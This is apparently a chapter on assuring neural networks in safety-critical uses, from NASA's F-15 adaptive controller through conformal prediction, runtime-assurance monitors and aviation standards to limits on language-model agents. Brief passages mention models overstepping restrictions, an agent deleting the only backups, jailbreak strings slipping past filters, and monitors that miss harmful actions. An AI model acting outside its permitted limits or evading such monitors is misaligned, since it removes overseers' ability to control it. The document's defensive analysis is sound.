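| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-input sub-network with 20 hidden neurons | 141 | 19,881 | 80 kilobytes |
| Deep vision network | 10 million | 10¹⁴ | 400 terabytes |
| Large language model | 1 trillion | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

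The first matrix would fit in the 256 kilobytes of working memory on the F-15's computer. The last is far too large for any computer to store, and the work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width.

A faster computer would solve only part of the problem. If a network has more weights than examples, the penalty on large weights alone determines how uncertain some combinations of weights are, so engineers could widen or narrow the error bar by changing the penalty.

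One way around the size problem is to calculate the Hessian for only part of the network, usually the last layer. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger et al., 2021) compares several such shortcuts. If the last layer of a runway detector receives 512 numbers, each output depends on 513 of that layer's weights, including a bias, and the Hessian for those weights has a manageable 263,169 entries. But this method treats the weights in every earlier layer as certain. If those layers convert an image of a wet taxiway into the same 512 numbers as an image of a runway, both images get the same error bar.

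Ensembles avoid the Hessian. Engineers train several networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their outputs to estimate uncertainty, a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularized in 2017. Suppose five runway detectors place a corner of the runway at pixel columns 409, 410, 411, 412 and 413. The standard deviation is 1.6 pixels. If they give 380, 402, 420, 431 and 455 in fog, the standard deviation is 28 pixels, which clearly indicates that the position is uncertain.

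The method takes five times as much computing as a single network, and it works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. Five networks trained on the square-nozzle data would probably have agreed on the same wrong derivative. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on increasingly distorted images. Ensembles did best in most cases, but every method's estimates became less reliable as the distortion increased.

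### Conformal prediction

Another replacement, conformal prediction, uses only the network's past errors, so the number of weights makes no difference. For the runway detector it works as follows:

- Engineers set aside n images with known runway positions, none of them used in training, and measure the detector's error on each one.
- They choose an acceptable miss rate α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
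- They sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, q.
- In use, the software reports the detector's output y as y ± q.

If t is the correct value for a new image, the guarantee is:

P(|t − y| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 images and a miss rate of 5%, k is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 6 pixels, the software reports every position with a margin of ±6 pixels, and at least 95% of these intervals will contain the correct value.

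The proof assumes that the old images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950. The proof doesn't require a normal distribution, a smooth function or a good network, though the interval will be wide if the network is poor.

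Guaranteeing a low miss rate requires many images. Because k can't be larger than n, a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 images, each from a separate approach.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied the method to this task in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They adjusted the boxes that standard detectors draw around a runway so that the boxes would meet a chosen level of reliability.

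### When the weather changes

The intervals can become unreliable when exchangeability fails. Suppose the engineers collected all 999 images in clear weather, and the detector's error exceeds 6 pixels on 5% of clear approaches but 30% of rainy ones. On a rainy day, three intervals in ten will miss the correct value. The software will still report ±6 pixels, because q is calculated from the stored errors and does not depend on the new image.

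Adding rainy images to the set only partly solves the problem, because the guarantee is an average over all approaches. If a tenth of the images and a tenth of the flights are rainy, the intervals could contain the correct value on 97% of clear approaches but only 77% of rainy ones and still meet the 95% guarantee overall.

A better solution is to calculate a separate q for each kind of weather. This restores the 95% in rain if the engineers have enough rainy images and something on the aircraft reliably detects rain. They can also divide each error by the ensemble's spread before sorting, so the interval widens when the networks disagree. That usually gives more useful intervals, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

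If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can give more weight to the stored errors from conditions that have become more common. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this preserves the guarantee, provided that the correct answer for a given image hasn't changed. This method can't help with snow if the engineers have no images of snow, because they have no stored errors from snow to give more weight to.

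The purpose of NASA's recommendation therefore still applies to the runway detector. Conformal prediction improves on the original method in one respect, because its guarantee does not require a theory about the weights. But the guarantee holds only while the weather stays within the conditions the engineers sampled, and someone has to detect when it does not.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, from research on the F-15, describes a novelty detector that draws a boundary around known data and flags anything outside it. The detector distinguishes brief disturbances from real failures by how long the unfamiliar inputs last and how far outside the boundary they are.

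An input's distance from the known data is a useful measure of how unfamiliar it is when a network takes only a handful of physical inputs. Distance is much less useful for images, because moving a camera slightly changes almost every pixel, while painting a closure cross on a runway changes few. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to recognize unfamiliar inputs, a problem known as out-of-distribution detection.

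The simplest way to estimate a classifier's confidence is to check its top score. A classifier usually converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100, and engineers can flag any picture whose highest percentage is low. But this percentage can be very high for pictures unlike anything in the training data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) generated images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, and a network classified them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

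A high percentage does not mean that the picture resembles the training data, and the mathematics of ReLU networks helps explain why. Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that if an input to such a network keeps growing in a fixed direction, the network's scores eventually grow in proportion to it. Suppose the scores for "runway" and "no runway" are 2 and 1, which convert to 73% and 27%. With an input ten times as large, the scores could be 20 and 10, and the percentage for "runway" would be 99.995%. Pixel values have an upper limit, so a camera image can't keep growing indefinitely.

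Another approach is to train a second network to estimate how probable each picture is. However, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) found that such networks, when trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures like those they were trained on. Smooth, simple pictures tend to get high probabilities whatever they show, so the network might rate a landing camera's view of plain grey fog as very typical.

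*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these methods confuse being hard to classify with being unfamiliar. A familiar runway half hidden by cloud can be hard to classify, and the network can classify an unfamiliar object as a runway with high confidence. The objection is convincing and explains why a detector that performs well on one pair of data sets can fail on another.

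False alarms are another problem. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 pictures, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Waiting to see whether an alarm lasts, as the F-15 researchers did, removes many false alarms, but there is little time to wait just before landing.

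It is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, since few people outside the developer know what was in the trillions of training tokens. A filter can flag text to which the model assigns very low probability, and this catches many of the meaningless strings that Zou and colleagues used to get past refusals. But the filter misses attacks in fluent English, and it also passes "delete the only backups" because that is an ordinary sentence.

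### Three measures of a language model's confidence

Developers estimate a language model's confidence in three main ways, and the results can differ widely for the same answer.

A model calculates a probability for each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of an answer's exact wording. This can understate the model's confidence in the answer itself. If a model has a 50% chance of replying "Paris", 30% of "It's Paris" and 15% of "The capital is Paris", it gives the same answer 95% of the time, although no single wording has a probability above 50%. After long written reasoning, the probability can be too high. Once a model has written "so the total must be 412", it is almost certain to give 412 as its answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

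Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. It is easy to get from any chatbot, but it is also generated text, and the model may have learned it from how people write about being sure. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and measure agreement. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning and calculated:

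H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers consist of seven that say 1912, two that say 1913 and one that says 1921, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method scored 0.79 on average, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher H than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and asking the model whether its answer was true gave about 70%.

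Agreement between a model's repeated answers has the same weakness as an ensemble. If the training text repeated a mistake, the model may give the same wrong answer ten times.

### What training does to calibration

A confidence estimate is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that a model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80%. Researchers usually sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the mismatch:

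calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 48 right, and assigns 60% confidence to 40 answers and gets 24 right. The first group's accuracy is 80%, which is 10 points below its confidence, and the second group's accuracy matches its confidence. The calibration error is therefore (60/100) × 0.10 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.06.

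A low calibration error does not by itself make a confidence estimate useful. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right has a calibration error of zero, but nobody could tell from its estimates which answers to check.

Training a model to predict the next token tends to produce good calibration, because it rewards accurate probabilities. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a calibration error of 0.007 on multiple-choice exam questions before the model was trained to be a helpful assistant, and 0.074 afterwards. One likely cause is the reward model, a second model that developers often train to predict which answers people will prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that such models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality.

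Tests have a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Alongside the paper, OpenAI published an example from a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
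| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has the higher accuracy score even though it made almost three times as many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence required. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

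Other measurements from 2025 show overconfidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* asked models for their confidence on very hard questions, and the leading models of early 2025 had calibration errors above 70 percentage points. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the organisers had kept only questions that earlier models got wrong. In November 2025, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of its factual questions correctly, the best result at the time, but gave a wrong answer instead of declining in 88% of the remaining cases. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) used questions that models should decline, such as ones with missing information, and found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average.

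These models are old by now, so the exact figures say little about current ones. The effect of the reward is likely to last longer, and developers can reverse it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence q with each answer and used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and the same answer with 10% confidence costs only 0.01. On one set of questions, ordinary training for correctness left a calibration error of 0.37, while training with this reward reduced it to 0.03 at almost the same accuracy. The improvement was smaller on questions unlike those used in training, which is the same limit that the runway detector meets in rain.

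A company with a narrow task can measure reliability on its own data. Suppose it has a model read each of 2,000 invoices five times and accepts a total only when all five readings agree. If it accepts 1,500 totals and all are correct, the 3/n limit puts the error rate among accepted totals below 0.2%. For this kind of work, the purpose of NASA's recommendation still applies, as long as new invoices resemble the old ones.

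### Confidence that an action is right

NASA's error bar estimated how far a control correction was likely to be from its correct value, where an error of 1% matters less than one of 50%. Confidence in a language model's answer is the probability that the answer is correct, which does not indicate how large a mistake would be. A model that is 95% likely to read an invoice correctly could still be wrong by a penny or by a million pounds when it misreads one.

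Neither claim is about whether an action is safe. This was already true on the F-15. During the jammed-stabilator flights, a narrow error bar around the pitch correction would not have warned pilots of the roll oscillation.

The gap is much wider for an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent finds a folder of old backups. The agent may estimate a 99% chance that the folder contains backups and a 99% chance that its command will delete them. Even if both estimates are well calibrated, deleting the folder can be a disaster if the user has no other copy.

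Long tasks add to the problem because confidence can be high at every step even when the agent will probably fail the task as a whole. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right and the errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

Developers could instead ask for the probability that the user would approve of an action, then compare it with what users decide. This lets developers measure the user's intention, and it would be useful for common choices such as which files to archive. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because a sample of users' decisions will probably contain none. Users also approve actions whose consequences they don't understand.

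The recommendation therefore does not work for a general-purpose agent's actions. Engineers can still estimate confidence in the facts the agent relies on, such as whether a file is a duplicate, but they need other evidence that the agent should delete the file.

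## Limiting what the network is allowed to do

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm its errors can do. This approach, called bounded authority, requires much less knowledge of the network than testing or analysing it does. A stop that keeps a rudder within 30 degrees works equally well whether the network commanding it has 141 weights or a trillion. But engineers need to know a lot about whatever the network controls, so the approach suits some systems much better than others.

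### Clipping, supervision and reversion on the F-15

The simplest limit is clipping, in which software replaces any output outside the pre-trained network's permitted range with the nearest value in that range, much as clamping does for inputs. Mackall and colleagues write that clipping eliminates outliers and makes the system more predictable. They advise engineers to test the clipped points and the points around them.

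Clipping can't correct a wrong value that falls within the limits. The coefficient in NASA's printed sample runs from about −0.0071 to 0.0073. If engineers used those values as limits, the network could return 0.0073 when the correct value was −0.0071, and the software would pass it on unchanged. That error would be 100% of the range, nearly seven times what the sample requirements allow.

Jacklin and colleagues want a supervisory controller above the adaptive one to decide when the adaptive controller may run. The supervisory controller works with yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the aircraft is at or below its maximum speed. Engineers can therefore check it with a model checker, a program that follows every possible path through a simplified model of the software and reports any that break a stated rule. Rockwell Collins did this for the mode logic of a flight guidance system for business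 and regional jets. Model checkers are much harder to apply to the learning part because its values vary continuously.

The third kind of limit, reversion to conventional control laws, mattered most in Generation II, whose learning network ran on a single research processor with no backup. Larson and colleagues explain that the main worry was a hardover, a false command that rapidly moves a control surface and holds it there. The team had a Lyapunov proof that the network's weights and tracking errors would stay bounded, but the proof did not cover faults in the computer running the network. The team therefore equipped the flight control computers with safety monitors that could disengage the network and return the aircraft to its conventional control laws. The pilot also required that disengaging the network not change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady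 flight.

The first monitor, which had fixed limits, did not work well enough. When the team inserted a pitch-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g as designed, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the aircraft's response was unacceptable, but the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit. The team then added a "floating limiter", which held the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

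Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, describe a floating limiter they designed for the same project. It calculated its limits from statistics of the signal, so a sudden jump could count as abnormal even if the aircraft could normally tolerate the value. Their full scheme checked for nine categories of abnormal situation, including sensor failures, low fuel, a faulty data connection, poor tracking of the commanded motion and unusually busy control surfaces. It also required the pilot to switch from the conventional control laws to the research control laws on the healthy aircraft before starting a simulated failure.

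### How runtime assurance works

Engineers now call the general form of this arrangement runtime assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, which Sha described as using "simplicity to control complexity", a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system, while a simpler, verified controller is available to replace it.

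The standards organisation ASTM turned this into requirements for aircraft in a standard known as F3269. In the current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the process works as follows:

1. The unverified function, such as a neural network, produces a command.
2. An input manager checks the data that the other trusted parts will use. For example, it rejects a compass heading above 360 degrees.
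3. A safety monitor compares the command, the aircraft's behaviour or both with a threshold.
4. If the threshold is crossed, a switch disconnects the unverified function and connects a fallback, which ASTM calls a recovery function.
5. The fallback keeps the aircraft safe, and the monitor may return control to the unverified function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

The threshold lies inside wider bounds that the aircraft must never leave. The space between the two gives the fallback room to work. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the system has failed, even if every part did what its programmers intended.

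ASTM also defines where the protection applies. If M is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R the set in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe, the system covers only the conditions in both:

coverage = M ∩ R

Designers must calculate this coverage and use the system only within it. ASTM also advises them to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

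Runtime assurance does not lower the standard of evidence. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and fallback need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If an error in that function could be catastrophic, both need evidence at level A, the most demanding in aviation. Runtime assurance helps because engineers can produce this evidence for a simple monitor, and developers can update the network with fewer changes to the certification.

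The best-known example protects aircraft from human error. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In ASTM's account of such systems, the pilot is the unverified function. One rescue can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a monitor can operate without any information about how the controller it overrides works.

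Agogino and colleagues' 2024 memorandum describes tools NASA has built for writing monitors. Ogma turns written requirements into monitoring programs for common flight software. It can use Copilot, a language whose compiler produces both the monitor's code and a formal proof that the code matches what the engineer specified. Another tool, R2U2, checks conditions that involve time, usually once or ten times a second. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, one such condition is that an aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not keep moving right for long.

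Copilot's proof rules out one source of error, but engineers can still specify the wrong condition. A proof that the first F-15 monitor triggered at exactly 6 g would not have made the monitor any more adequate.

### What the argument assumes

In Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the company accepts that a learned component may still contain surprises and relies on the architecture to keep them from affecting safety. That conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

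- Harm shows in quantities that the monitor can measure.
- Engineers know which values of those quantities are safe.
- The monitor detects trouble early enough for the fallback to work.
- The fallback is safe in the situation in which it takes over.
- The monitor and fallback are simpler than the network and fail independently of it.

None of these premises concerns how the network works, which makes the argument attractive for very large networks. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid if the real system differs significantly from the engineers' model of it. They also point out that runtime assurance adds parts that can fail, and advise against it where a simple controller would be good enough.

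### How late can the monitor switch?

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to switch earlier, while the car can still stop.

Suppose the car travels at speed v, can brake at a rate a, and needs a time τ to detect the problem and apply the brakes. The monitor must switch when the distance to the wall is still at least:

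d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 40 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch at least 50 metres from the wall. If it switches at 45 metres, the car will have only 35 metres left when the brakes come on and will hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

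This assumes the network holds a steady speed during the delay, but a faulty network might accelerate. The table shows how the required distance grows under less favourable assumptions.

| What happens during the delay | Delay | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network holds its speed | 0.5 s | 5 | 50 m |
| The network accelerates at 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 5 | 57 m |
| The network accelerates, and the monitor checks only once a second | 1.5 s | 5 | 93 m |
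| The same, on a wet road | 1.5 s | 2.5 | 153 m |

A monitor designed for the last row would be safe in all four cases, but it would take over from a good network that was about to brake normally at 100 metres. If this happened often, the owner might switch the monitor off. Engineers can reduce the conflict by making the monitor faster or by measuring how wet the road is instead of always assuming the worst.

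The fixed limit on the F-15 acted too late, like a monitor that switches at 45 metres. By the time the aircraft reached 6 g, it was already going to exceed what the team could accept.

### The F-15 when the damage is real

Most of the premises hold for the F-15. Accelerometers measure the loads that could break the aircraft, and engineers know roughly how much load the structure can take. The floating limiter solved the problem of late detection. The monitors ran in the flight control computers, not on the research processor that ran the network, so a fault in that processor would not disable them. Their sensors were not entirely separate, however, so Napolitano and colleagues included sensor failures among the conditions their scheme checked.

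The usefulness of the fallback depends more on circumstances. In the flight tests, the aircraft was healthy and the flight control system simulated failures. Napolitano and colleagues' scheme could end the simulated failure and restore the conventional control laws at the same time, which returned the pilot to an ordinary F-15. If a stabilator really jammed, software could not free it, and the pilot would be left with conventional control laws on a damaged aircraft, which is the situation the network was meant to improve.

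NASA's advice therefore applies fully to the pre-trained network on an undamaged aircraft. For a damaged aircraft, engineers would need either separate evidence that the conventional control laws are still safe or a different fallback. Reverting to the conventional laws may still be right if the network is issuing hardovers, but both options would be dangerous.

### An independent check on the runway detector

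Clipping is almost useless for the runway detector, which outputs a position in the image. If the detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the position it outputs can still be within the allowed range. The monitor needs another source for the runway's position.

Satellite navigation is the obvious candidate for checking the detector. If the aircraft knows its own position and has the surveyed position of the runway in a database, it can use simple geometry to work out where the runway should appear in the image. Even a position that is several metres out can reveal that the detector has chosen a taxiway more than a hundred metres away, though it can't confirm that the detector is accurate to a metre. At airports with an instrument landing system, the aircraft can also compare the detector's output with radio beams from the ground.

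A second neural network on the same camera would be a much weaker check, because fog or a dirty lens would affect both. A monitor that uses the detector's own output has a similar weakness. Agogino and colleagues allow monitors to use unverified signals from the network, which helps them detect erratic changes in its output. But if the taxiing network wrongly places the aircraft in the middle of the runway, a monitor that relies on this estimate won't detect that the aircraft is near the edge.

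Even satellite navigation isn't a fully independent check. Engineers may have labeled the training images using the same survey that the monitor relies on, so a mistake in it could affect both the detector and the monitor. In practice, an airline may also want the camera mainly for places without landing beams or times when satellite signals are jammed. The detector would then have no independent check when the aircraft depends on it most.

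The fallback is good because pilots routinely abandon a landing, climb away and try again, but the manoeuvre takes time and height. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second on a normal three-degree slope descends about 3.7 metres every second. If the monitor waits three seconds to confirm that a disagreement is real, the aircraft flies 210 metres and loses 11 metres of height before it begins to climb.

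Suppose engineers can show that the climb is safe when it starts at 30 metres or higher, and that the monitor works wherever satellite signals are available. The climb and the monitor then protect against the detector's errors only above 30 metres and with a signal. Below that height, a pilot has to be able to see the runway and take over. An aircraft without a pilot would need another monitor and fallback for the last few seconds before landing, which are the most dangerous.

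The purpose of NASA's recommendation therefore applies to the runway detector, but the evidence has to come from an independent sensor and a tested climb rather than from a range of permitted outputs.

### Which limits work on an agent

Companies can restrict a language model agent in several ways that resemble NASA's limits.

| Limit on the agent | Closest equivalent on the F-15 | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
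| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions for certain files and tools | Using the network in only part of the flight envelope | Use of anything not on the list | The agent damages a file it may edit |
| An isolated environment | Recording the network's outputs without connecting them to the controller | Direct changes to outside systems | Somebody copies harmful code out and runs it |
| A spending cap | Clipping | Any payment above the cap | A smaller payment goes to the wrong person |
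| Human approval | A pilot who can disengage the network | Actions that the reviewer rejects | The reviewer approves a harmful action |

Spending caps are the closest match, because a payment is a number and a company can decide how much it can afford to lose. The company needs to cap total spending as well as each payment, since an agent with a limit of $100 per payment could still spend $20,000 in a day by making 200 payments.

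Permissions and spending caps also satisfy the premise about simplicity. An operating system can refuse to open a file without interpreting why the agent requested it, and a payment system can enforce a cap by comparing two numbers. Engineers can test these checks thoroughly, and replacing the language model does not change them.

An agent is easier to protect than an aircraft in one respect, because it can usually stop. Stopping halfway through a report does no harm, but stopping while moving customer records between two databases could leave some records in neither. Companies can avoid this by copying the records first, or by using database software that either completes a whole group of changes or undoes all of them.

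Timing is harder because a deletion or a payment may take effect almost at once, with no equivalent of the car's braking distance. The monitor has to check the action before it happens, or the company has to create a delay, for example by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes.

### Text and code have no safe range

These limits work poorly when the harm comes from what the agent writes. A company can cap the length of a reply to a customer, but length doesn't show whether the reply is safe. Either "you can take both medicines" or the slightly longer "you cannot take both medicines" could be the dangerous one. The monitor has no number to measure, and an engineer cannot write down a range of safe replies.

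Limits on what an agent is allowed to do can also miss mistakes in the code it writes. If an agent reverses a comparison in a program that decides who gets a refund, the program may pay everyone who should get nothing. The agent may finish its work without breaking any of its limits, and an isolated environment contains the mistake only until the company installs the program.

Filters can catch harmful text that has a recognisable format, such as card numbers. For anything that depends on meaning, a company would probably have to use another language model as the monitor. This can be worthwhile, but the monitor is then about as complicated as the agent and may have picked up the same errors from similar training text. The argument for runtime assurance then no longer applies, because it depends on a simple monitor that engineers can verify.

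A human reviewer can understand the text and also act as the fallback, which ASTM allows a person to do. However, a reviewer who spends a minute on each action can check only 480 in an eight-hour day. Even if every action is reviewed, some harmful ones may get through. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 90% of those, a product that carries out a million actions a day will still carry out 100 harmful ones.

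The company can require approval only for actions it can't undo, but someone first has to identify them. The reviewer should also see the exact command or message, because an agent's summary could leave out something important.

NASA's recommendation on output limits therefore applies in full to an agent's payments and to other quantities whose safe range a company knows. It doesn't work for unrestricted text and code. Permissions and human review can still reduce the harm from those outputs, but they can't guarantee that every error will be tolerable.

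### A short list of prescriptions

An agent's output is easier to limit if the agent has to choose from a short list. Suppose a company's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only for a few topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

The list limits prescriptions much as clipping limits numbers, because experts can consider every treatment in advance and leave out the dangerous ones. The fallback is also fairly good, since a patient whose skin reacts badly can stop the treatment and see a doctor. This makes it more reasonable to review prescriptions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand, although later review can only help prevent further harmful prescriptions, not the first.

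The stages also produce evidence from real use. If the physicians can recognise a harmful decision and find none among the first 500 patients, the 3/n limit on the rate of harmful decisions is 0.6%. A rate that high would be far too high for a drug that could kill somebody, but it may be acceptable for a mild skin treatment.

As with clipping, a choice from the list can still be wrong. The patient may be allergic to the treatment, or may not have acne at all. In the second case, the main harm could be a delay in diagnosing something more serious, and physicians would not detect the error by checking the prescription alone. They therefore need to review the photographs or symptoms the decision was based on as well as the treatment.

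A limit also has to hold in practice. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had sometimes acted outside their restrictions. For prescriptions, a separate program could enforce the list by rejecting every drug that is not on it. If the company later adds a stronger drug, the first 500 patients will provide little evidence about it, so physicians should go back to approving each prescription for that drug before the patient receives it.

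## What aviation standards and AI safety cases have kept

Since 2024, aviation regulators and standards bodies have kept much of the NASA guidance for networks that resemble the pre-trained one on the F-15, and have mostly postponed deciding what evidence to accept for other kinds. Developers of general-purpose models can't postpone that decision, because their models are already in use. Some use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

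### NASA's advice in 2024

Agogino and colleagues wrote their memorandum to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry as they develop rules and standards for learned components. The memorandum mainly covers feedforward networks that engineers train offline with labelled data and then leave unchanged. The pre-trained F-15 network and a typical runway detector fit this description, but the F-15's learning networks do not. A language model doesn't fit it either, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input, and because developers usually train it partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying correct ones.

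The memorandum mentions a slower alternative to learning in flight. Developers can collect data in service, train a new network on the ground and install it in place of the old one. The network then improves over time, but each version stays fixed long enough for engineers to test it. This would suit a runway detector that has trouble with the lights at a new airport, but it would not help a pilot whose aircraft has just lost part of a wing, the kind of emergency the F-15 project was about.

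Data adequacy is still central. Agogino and colleagues want data to be at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. They also define evidence more carefully than the 2002 report did, as a record of the work and a statement that somebody can check. A folder of test results isn't evidence until an engineer adds a claim such as "the error was below two pixels on 4,900 of these 5,000 images".

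They do not say how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality, but plan to address this in a later revision. An engineer could produce every kind of evidence they list and still not know whether 5,000 images are enough. The 2002 report gave numbers, such as 100 examples per weight, but that number had little support. Leaving the question open is more honest, though it leaves the hardest decision to the certification authority.

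### What Pullum changed

Laura Pullum's 2007 book with Taylor and Darrah took engineers through IEEE's standard stage by stage. Pullum's later article on verifying AI, in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, surveys problems and possible solutions but gives no such procedure. It treats the AI element as a subsystem that engineers check, along with its connections to the rest of the system, as they would any other.

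Pullum still considers many techniques in the older books relevant, including those in the 2007 guide, but holds that deep learning has added problems they do not solve. These include validating the data, reduced determinism, and the difficulty of explaining individual outputs.

The article's newer methods include metamorphic testing, which helps when nobody has the correct answer. Engineers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, if a runway detector places the runway at column 300 of an image 1,000 pixels wide, it should place it at column 700 when the image is mirrored. If it places it at 640, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, and engineers can tell this without labeling either image. The method can't replace labels, since a network that always outputs 500 would pass. It can also help with narrow uses of language models. Reordering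 the lines on an invoice, for instance, should not change the total the model reports.

### The draft standard for machine learning in aircraft

The standards organisations SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The committee's first document, a statement of concerns titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), assesses whether existing standards suit machine learning. The main gap is traceability, because nobody can trace a trained network's design back to the requirements.

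SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first edition covers only networks that are trained on labelled data and do not adapt in use. It also goes no higher than design assurance level C. These levels, from A (the strictest) to E, set how much evidence a component needs, based on how severe the effects of its failure could be. The table gives the usual limits on failure rates for large airliners. Its last column shows how many failure-free hours would demonstrate each rate with 95% confidence, based on the 3/n limit.

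| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The limits apply to failures of an aircraft's functions, and regulators do not normally assign a failure rate to software. Still, the table shows why level C is a reasonable place to stop. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would collect 300,000 hours in one year, but would need 10,000 years to reach 3 billion. Above level C, engineers would have to rely mostly on something other than testing, and they have little else for a deep network. SAE International and EUROCAE explain stopping at C more generally, as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

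The draft covers the type of training used for the pre-trained F-15 network, but probably not the network's purpose. A wrong derivative could make an aircraft uncontrollable, so a network that supplied derivatives without any protection would need level A. A runway detector that guides an automatic landing in fog would also need level A, while one that only gives extra information to a watching pilot might stay within level C.

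Engineers can get around the limit by bounding the network's authority. ARP4754, the existing standard for developing aircraft systems, lets them assign a lower level to a component if another, independent component can prevent the dangerous failure. A level C network might therefore work beside a level A monitor, even where a failure of both would be catastrophic. Runtime assurance is more important here than it was on the F-15, because it may be the only way to use a learned component in a critical function.

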